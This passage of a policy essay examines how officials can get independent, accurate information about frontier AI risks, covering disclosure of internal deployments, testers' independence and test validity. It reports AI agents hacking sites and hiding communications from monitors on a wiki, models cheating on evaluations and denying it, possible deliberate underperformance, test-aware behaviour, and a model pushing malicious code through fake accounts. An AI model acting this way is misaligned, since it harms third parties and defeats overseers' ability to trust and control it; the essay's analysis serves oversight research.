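Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, make the most detailed proposal for closing this gap. They are concerned with models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes a developer's research, development or infrastructure. This includes models that the public can also use, if staff use them for such work. A compromised or misaligned model in that position could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code, or corrupt the data used to train its successor. They want developers to disclose four kinds of information:

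- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors them, whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behavior.
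- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if a model behaves worryingly.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons for secrecy. Competitors could learn about a new model long before its release, and news that a company had moved computing power to internal research might push rivals to do the same. Attackers, or the models themselves, could use details of safeguards to get around them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and share the sensitive parts with regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. That would address most of the commercial objection, although they concede that a company may still suffer if a regulator reacts badly to what it discloses.

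Their proposal would give officials much more information, but that information would still come from the developer. An outside check need not be expensive if the company allows it. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks of one expert's time costs little, so the main obstacle was getting the company's permission.

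Employees can also see these models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. According to Infobae's account of the story, many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources also described tests in which the systems had been difficult or at times impossible to control.

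Neither company's published response directly disputed that account. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurts the company. The spokesperson cited delays in training a recent model while the company strengthened security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Restricting models this way would reduce misuse by customers but leave outsiders with even less to examine.

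The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the story can't show what share of staff agree. Their concerns have some support on the record. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The letter did not ask for a slowdown now, and its signers did not necessarily think any particular model was unsafe. The Axios story does establish fairly well that people with access to the models disagree about a question of public safety, and that officials without access can't tell who is right.

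### How much developers disclose

A team led by Stanford researchers compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

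Part of the fall comes from changes to the indicators and to the list of companies, so it does not show that the same companies became a third less open. The index also measures how much companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are accurate. Still, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) also described companies in April as growing less transparent as their models became more powerful.

Other forms of disclosure have grown. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, which gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. It doesn't include the test results for the company's latest model. Bengio and colleagues also found that most risk management was still voluntary, so a company could usually change its plan.

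Defenders of the developers could reply that an average score misses how candid the leading companies have been about their worst failures. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that staff had missed warnings and that its training may have rewarded some of the behavior behind the attack. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI announced it was slowing the release of its Astra model over possible critical cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic set out safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September OpenAI had also published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior and a framework for disclosing more, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

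This counts in the companies' favor, especially since no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. Much of what the public knows about loss of control comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. But the public can't tell from these disclosures what the companies left out. One way to find out how much officials depend on companies to volunteer information is to ask what anyone else could have discovered if a company had kept quiet.

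### If the company had stayed silent

If OpenAI had said nothing about the attack on Hugging Face, officials would still have known from the victim that AI agents were responsible and roughly what they had reached. But Hugging Face wrongly suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Officials would probably have looked for a criminal or a foreign government, when the problem was a leading developer's failure to contain a test. Investigators with subpoenas might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, but they would still have needed OpenAI's records, or an employee willing to talk, to learn about the warnings in May and June.

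OpenAI did stay silent about another incident. Its agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

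Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective used the wiki's public pages to count more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and found that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. They could also see that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, which suggested that staff had found out. But they could not establish what executives knew or when. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

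Once people knew what to look for, six independent investigations identified more than 10 previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorized communication, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). If OpenAI's disclosures had been nearly complete, these investigations should mostly have found sites that it had already named. The activity did not amount to hacking, so it is weaker evidence of whether companies conceal serious attacks. It was also unusually easy to trace, because the agents wrote on public pages and many used OpenAI's name.

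Some of the evidence was on the government's own computers. Education Week reported that the research lab Transluce had found a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website by agents apparently from OpenAI. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. The Department of Education said its reviews had found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. Federal agencies can search their own logs for such attempts without asking a developer, but those logs won't show a failure that stayed within a company's network.

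## What makes a source independent

The third premise is that developers' voluntary disclosures are not reliable enough on their own. A company that publishes only accurate results can still mislead officials by choosing tests its model is likely to pass or by leaving out a test that went badly.

If developers' reports need checking, someone else has to check them, but most of the people able to do so have some tie to the companies. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) observed in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the people able to run expert evaluations at scale mainly work for the AI labs. Requiring testers to have no past or present connection to a developer would exclude many of the most competent ones. It is more useful to ask where someone with a stake in the finding could have changed it.

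### Four questions

A source is independent to the extent that no party with a stake in its findings controls its data, methods, funding or right to publish.

1. Who supplies the data? Testers can examine only the model, logs or records they receive, which may differ from what the public uses.
2. Who chooses the tests? A model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody looked for.
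3. Who pays and employs the testers? People who hope for another contract, or for a job at the company, have a reason to go easy on it.
4. Who decides on publication? Whoever has this power can bury an unwelcome result without changing a word of it.

Few real sources do well on all four. The table gives typical answers for five hard cases.

| Source | Who supplies the data | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
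|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test on a copy from the developer | Developer | Government | Taxpayers | Government, within its agreement with the developer |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Auditor and developer | Developer | Usually the developer |
| Academic using free credits | Developer, through its public model | Academic | University, with help from the developer | Academic |
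| Rival company reporting a flaw | Developer, through its public model | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Whistleblower who holds shares | Whistleblower, from company records | Often the developer | Developer | Whistleblower |

A government tester who relies on the developer for access may get narrower results, and may be testing a different model from the one the public uses. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its developer had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer's hosting limited which tests they could run. As a result, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall estimate of the model's hacking skill on a single set of 41 tasks, and this estimate is less certain than those for other models. The institutes tested closed American models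 with some safeguards disabled that are on in the public versions, so an official could easily mistake the results for what an ordinary customer can get. Officials can partly address this by testing the public version after release.

When a model's weights are public, testers can download it and need nothing more from the developer. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, 22 days after its release.

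An auditor hired by the developer isn't necessarily compromised, since companies pay their financial auditors too. The larger problem is that the developer can usually end the arrangement. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An auditor has much more freedom if the developer must pay it but can't dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

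Free credits from an AI company are usually a minor problem. They save an academic some money, but the academic still chooses the tests and publishes the results. Even a researcher who pays full price depends on the company, which can close the account. Losing access matters most to someone who has built several years of work around one company's models.

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026 began with a finding by researchers at Amazon. Amazon sells its own AI models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had conflicting interests. Anthropic dismissed Amazon's report in a blog post, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A reporter told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

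A rival's motives matter much less if someone neutral can reproduce the flaw. A government tester could run Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and on competing models to find out whether it worked and whether Fable 5 was unusually vulnerable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

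A whistleblower who holds shares in the company stands to lose money if a warning drives the price down, which makes a warning from them more credible and a reassurance less so. This doesn't apply to someone who has already sold their shares or is about to join a competitor. The same reasoning applies to companies. OpenAI's admission that its staff missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack deserves more weight than its assurances about its current safeguards, because the admission went against its interests.

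### Whether a financial stake changes findings

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled figures from 75 papers that compared the results of manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with those of other studies. It is a review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

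Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation, since a manufacturer that pays for trials only when it expects a drug to work will get more good results. But industry-funded studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, which is harder to explain by the choice of trials.

The industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. An official who checked each study for sloppy work would have missed the difference. That difference could come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. For AI, this suggests that officials should ask which tests a developer chose not to run or report, as well as whether it ran the published ones properly.

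The medical evidence is poor on harms, which are closer to the subject of AI safety. The review estimated that industry-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favorable results about harm, but this estimate came from only four papers. Its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could make products look much safer or somewhat more dangerous. AI developers also have less consistent incentives than drug makers, because an alarming result can make a model look powerful.

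*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, uses tobacco as a warning about industries that control the research on their own products. Cigarette companies publicly disputed that smoking was deadly even though they had internal evidence that it was. The report draws on this history to argue for transparency and outside verification.

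Tobacco money also influenced research outside the companies. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke. Among reviews by authors with ties to the industry, 94% concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Differences in the quality of the articles did not explain the gap.

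The tobacco case shows how badly an industry can distort research on its products, but it is an extreme case and weak evidence about how much AI developers distort theirs. AI developers have publicly warned that their products could be dangerous and have published embarrassing findings about them, both of which cigarette companies avoided for decades.

Comparing developers' tests with outsiders' tests of the same AI models would be better, but few such comparisons exist. In the best-known one, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The research group Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public version the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the public model differed from the one it had tested in December. OpenAI's original chart had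 also included a lower score close to Epoch's. The announcement was therefore misleading about the product people could buy, though not necessarily false. Epoch was not fully independent, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It still published a result that was awkward for its funder, probably because it controlled its tests and whether to publish the results.

There is also some evidence that outsiders find what developers miss. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute discovered. But these examples come from the developers' own reports, so they can't show how often developers leave out outsiders' findings. The full version of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 uses both CAISI's own tests and the developer's reported results. Comparing the two kinds of results for dozens of models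 would show whether developers' figures are consistently higher or lower than outsiders', and by how much. No such large comparison appears to exist.

A modest version of the third premise therefore holds. The medical evidence and OpenAI's silence about the German wiki are reason enough to check what developers disclose, but they aren't enough for officials to determine how large a correction to make or, in some cases, its direction.

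### Independence from politicians

Government testers don't depend on AI companies for their salaries, but they answer to politicians, who also have a stake in the results. An administration might want American products to look safe, Chinese products to look dangerous, or a company it is fighting with to look reckless. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has run into political trouble over AI testing under both parties.

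In October 2024, during the Biden administration, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized this kind of test, called red teaming, as part of a NIST program. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

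NIST never published the report, as a participant confirmed in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, described the exercise a year later but still identified the agency only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

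If *Wired*'s sources are right, officials guessed that the report would be unwelcome to the new administration and withheld it without being ordered to. Company representatives attended the exercise and could learn about the weaknesses in their own products, but other agencies and businesses using the same software had no report to consult.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a political reason for turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He also said CAISI would ensure that commercial systems met national security standards.

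In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and sources said Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk relayed a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked for Anthropic.

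Past employment at a company that CAISI tests is a reasonable concern, but it would have applied to Burns's work for OpenAI as well, and to Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who had also worked there. The administration was in a long dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some officials thought this was the real reason for Burns's departure, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

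The same *Journal* article said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. According to its sources, the halt was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. Asked about the changes, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

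Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use detailed results. The order lets the NSA director decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

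The halt was partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. Since CAISI was renamed in 2025, every model assessment on NIST's list of CAISI news that names its model has been about a Chinese one. The last published government tests devoted to particular American models seem to be those the British and American institutes ran together in late 2024, on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude. UK AISI lists these tests among its publications.

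So the lack of public reports on American models began well before June 2026. The published assessments may all be accurate, and they use American models for comparison. But the federal government has published detailed findings about the weaknesses of Chinese models and very little about the weaknesses of the models most Americans use. This is as one-sided as a developer publishing only its competitors' failures.

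Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November 2026 officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the unit more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit and pointed to Trump's task force and the report on AI's risks.

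The White House has also been secretive about how the testing works. In September, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records about the voluntary testing framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

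Much of this history depends on anonymous sources, and none of it shows that a politician changed a CAISI finding. It does show that the White House can remove CAISI's director and decide what CAISI publishes. Publication matters even though the claim is about what the government knows. Officials can read an unpublished report, but Congress, state health departments and hospitals also have decisions to make, and outside scientists can't correct a report they haven't seen. Testers may also stop looking for bad news if they expect their superiors to withhold it.

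A source's independence is at risk when the people a finding might embarrass can decide whether anyone else sees it. Working closely with political leaders does not necessarily create that risk. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer, but the institute's findings still appear in American companies' reports.

### What a legal duty to publish can do

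CAISI has no legal duty to publish its assessments of models, so the halt in June did not violate one. Congress could create such a duty, and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows how much protection that might give. In 1986, Congress made the office responsible for live-fire tests after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armored vehicle's performance. By law, the office must post its annual reports to Congress online.

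The office nevertheless took all of its reports off its public website, and now only people with a Defense Department identity card can open them. A defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of the military's weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times. That concern makes sense for new reports, but adversaries have had years to copy the old ones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the office to save money, which reduced its staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

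The legal duty did not keep the reports public, but it gave Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross a specific obligation to point to when they demanded an explanation by a deadline. Budd could only ask the White House to let CAISI publish. A law for CAISI would probably work better if it also protected the director from dismissal without cause and required the unit to send its full findings to Congress, so that no single official could withhold them from everyone.

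### Whether developers are the best judges

Defenders of the developers can argue that seeking independent sources is a mistake, because nobody understands a model as well as the people who trained it. They know what went into it, can test early versions, and can often tell a real danger from a quirk of the test. A developer also gains nothing from a disaster, which could ruin the company and harm its staff along with everyone else. Outsiders with less knowledge may raise false alarms, and the earlier example with invented numbers showed that an inaccurate test can be worse than none.

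AI developers have the relevant expertise and generally want to avoid disasters, but that wish gives them a much stronger reason to find out about a risk than to tell anyone else. A company that discovers a serious flaw can fix it quietly, or it might decide that the risk is acceptable when delay would let a competitor get ahead. It could make either decision in good faith without officials knowing there was a decision to make.

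The organization that knows a technology best does not have to control the findings about it. Carmakers know their cars better than any regulator does, yet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes the cars itself, analyzes the data and shares the results with the public, as the Associated Press pointed out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a similar arrangement in AI, with independent evaluators inside the labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The evaluators could question the engineers every day and remain independent, provided that someone other than the company paid them and the company could not remove them for an unwelcome result.

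A developer's engineers could help design the tests and explain strange results, while the evaluators added tests that the company had not seen in advance. The company could read a draft and correct factual errors. If the draft revealed a flaw that attackers could use, the company could ask for time to fix it, with an agreed deadline so that it could not delay publication indefinitely. If the two sides still disagreed about a finding, the evaluators could print the company's objection beside it.

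## What makes information about AI risk accurate

The fourth premise is that sources other than the developers can supply accurate information in time to be useful. Independence improves accuracy only up to a point, because a tester with no stake in the result can still ask the wrong question, use the model badly or study too few people.

### From a test score to a public danger

A test score describes how a model did on a set of tasks. Officials want to know something else, such as whether releasing the model makes an attack on a hospital more likely. To get from the score to the danger, they have to accept four claims:

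1. The test measures the skill its designers had in mind.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The skill would matter to a real attacker or patient.
4. The model's safeguards fail often enough for people to get at the skill.

Cheating by AI models can undermine claims about what a test measures, because a model that copies an answer can score as well as one that works it out. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor check, because they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as minimums, since its monitoring may have missed some attempts.

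A test can also leave out the difficulties of real work. OpenAI noted in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) that everyday lab work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built on pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still be little help to someone whose cells keep dying for no obvious reason.

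Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Researchers do this by rewording prompts, giving the model software tools, or training it further on similar tasks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, acknowledged that its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much from a model as a determined attacker might. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Automated tests take days, while thorough testing by experts can take several weeks.

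Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how capable a model appears. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records leading up to 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge their scores did not reflect. An attacker who knew enough to supply the hint could therefore get more from the model than its score suggests, while a novice might not. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score.

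Whether a skill matters outside the test depends on what the test left out. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in just over five hours. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That reasonably describes the model's skill, because it did original security research that the testers hadn't seen from a model before. But the network had no human defenders, so the model might succeed less often against a company whose staff were trying to stop it. Similarly, a model that answers medical exam questions perfectly could still give dangerous advice to a patient who forgets to mention a second medication.

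The AI Security Institute's testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). However, finding a general way around them took several hours with a newer model, up from minutes with the previous generation. Several hours of expert work would put off most casual users, but probably not an organized group.

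### One biological question, step by step

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether a chatbot could help someone with almost no lab training make a virus. In the trial, novices with AI finished the core tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet.

The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they practiced measuring liquids, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. Nobody told them how to do these tasks, and they had to decide which supplies to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial, but funders had no authority over its design.

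People with AI finished at 0.79 times the rate of people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, that interval runs from about 2% to 17% of AI users finishing. The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected when they planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

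The trial does well at measuring the right skill. Participants had to produce working samples, which is much closer to the real concern than answering questions about virology. However, they did the tasks as separate exercises, and some were simpler than the real-world versions.

The trial was weaker at eliciting the models' full ability. Participants got four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyze. On computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. The lab trial therefore measured how much mid-2025 models helped inexperienced people, which may be much less than the models were capable of. More use might not have helped, because the heaviest AI users were no better at growing cells than the lightest.

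The trial's results could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Half the participants came from biological fields, and the laboratory gave them equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules did not allow.

The models' safety filters were off during the trial, so its results can't show what an ordinary customer would get. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. That figure also comes from 2025 models, and may be too high for current ones if safeguards have kept improving.

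An official could fairly conclude that mid-2025 models, with their filters off, probably did not make novices several times as likely to succeed at this kind of lab work. The trial doesn't support the claim that chatbots are no help to terrorists, and it provides little evidence about the models of December 2026.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can distort test results, just as a driver who notices an examiner will drive more carefully than usual. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

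In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found evidence in the model's internal activity that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The forum writer cheema objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, this changed the model's behavior.

This can make a clean result much less reliable. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the better test caught 80% of dangerous models. If half of the dangerous models recognize that test and behave well because of it, the test catches only 40%, the same as the weaker test that officials were better off ignoring. The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is then about 6.9%, but officials would think it was 2.4%. The testers would have made no mistake, and their report would look the same as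 if no model had recognized the test.

When a model seems to think a test isn't real, a bad result loses less of its value as evidence than a good result does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic model that often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

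Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that think a lot about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a given model will misbehave.

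Tests of ability have the same weakness, because a model could deliberately underperform and the score alone wouldn't reveal it. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests while showing more signs of being aware that it was being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model might be underperforming on purpose.

### Why honest testers disagree

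Two teams that agree on what a model did can still disagree about why it did it. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

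In separate investigations, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would mean that the danger had fallen, but if the newer models were only better at recognizing tests, it might not have.

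Others disagree because they count differently. In the lab trial, Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right DNA pieces for the assembly task because their requests included those pieces. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

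In the original count, about 21% of the people with the right materials succeeded, which makes lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. In the new count, about 41% did, and the models' bad advice accounts for much more of the failure. The difference affects predictions because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The counts differ because one team recorded what people asked for and the other recorded what they used, not because either team was careless.

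Results can also conflict because of differences in the model version or computing power, as happened when OpenAI and Epoch AI published very different mathematics scores for o3. Some apparent disagreements are due to chance. The top two agents in LabBench scored 40.8% and 40.5%, with error ranges that almost completely overlap, so a second run could easily reverse their order.

Officials can sort out many of these conflicts if each report states five things. The lab trial shows what that looks like in practice.

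| What to state | In the lab trial | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Leading mid-2025 models from three developers, including two released during the trial | Applying an old result to a new model |
| Safeguards on or off | Safety filters off | Confusing what an attacker could get with what a customer gets |
| Effort spent | 39 four-hour sessions, after four hours of AI training | Treating a hurried test like a thorough one |
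| Comparison group | 76 novices with the internet but no AI | Crediting the model with what people could do anyway |
| Error range | 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without AI | Reading "no difference found" as "no difference" |

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, would also include how much remains unmeasured (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). The lab trial, for example, did not measure whether a novice could get the materials and set up a laboratory. All of this is realistic to ask for. Google's safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), already has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing, and evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

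### Whether official tests would give false assurance

Even good reporting on AI risks can't make up for the lack of a way to measure them, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued in a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation. According to Khan, the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and it lacks agreed methods even for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it tests. Khan warned that this could lend the government's credibility to what is effectively industry preference, and said a more modest body without that authority would be better.

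One serious worry is that a hospital may relax its own precautions when it hears the government has tested a model, even if the test had nothing to do with patients. AISI shares some of this caution, and wrote in its early lessons that the science was too new for testers to certify a system as safe. NIST's November draft on measuring uplift begins to address one of the gaps, but NIST has not finalized it.

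The objection is much stronger for some risks than for others. Experts can disagree about the best test of hacking skill and still agree that a model broke into a network. They have no such clear evidence about loss of control before it happens, because a model that follows its instructions in a thousand tests may ignore them in a situation nobody thought to test.

One reply is that officials can combine several tests. OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for bad behavior, and says that together these give stronger evidence than any of them alone. Using the invented numbers, suppose officials run three of the weaker tests, which each catch only 40% of dangerous models, and delay a model if any test flags it. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the three together catch about 78% of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 27% of safe ones. The expected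 loss is about 3.8 units, compared with 5 for always delaying.

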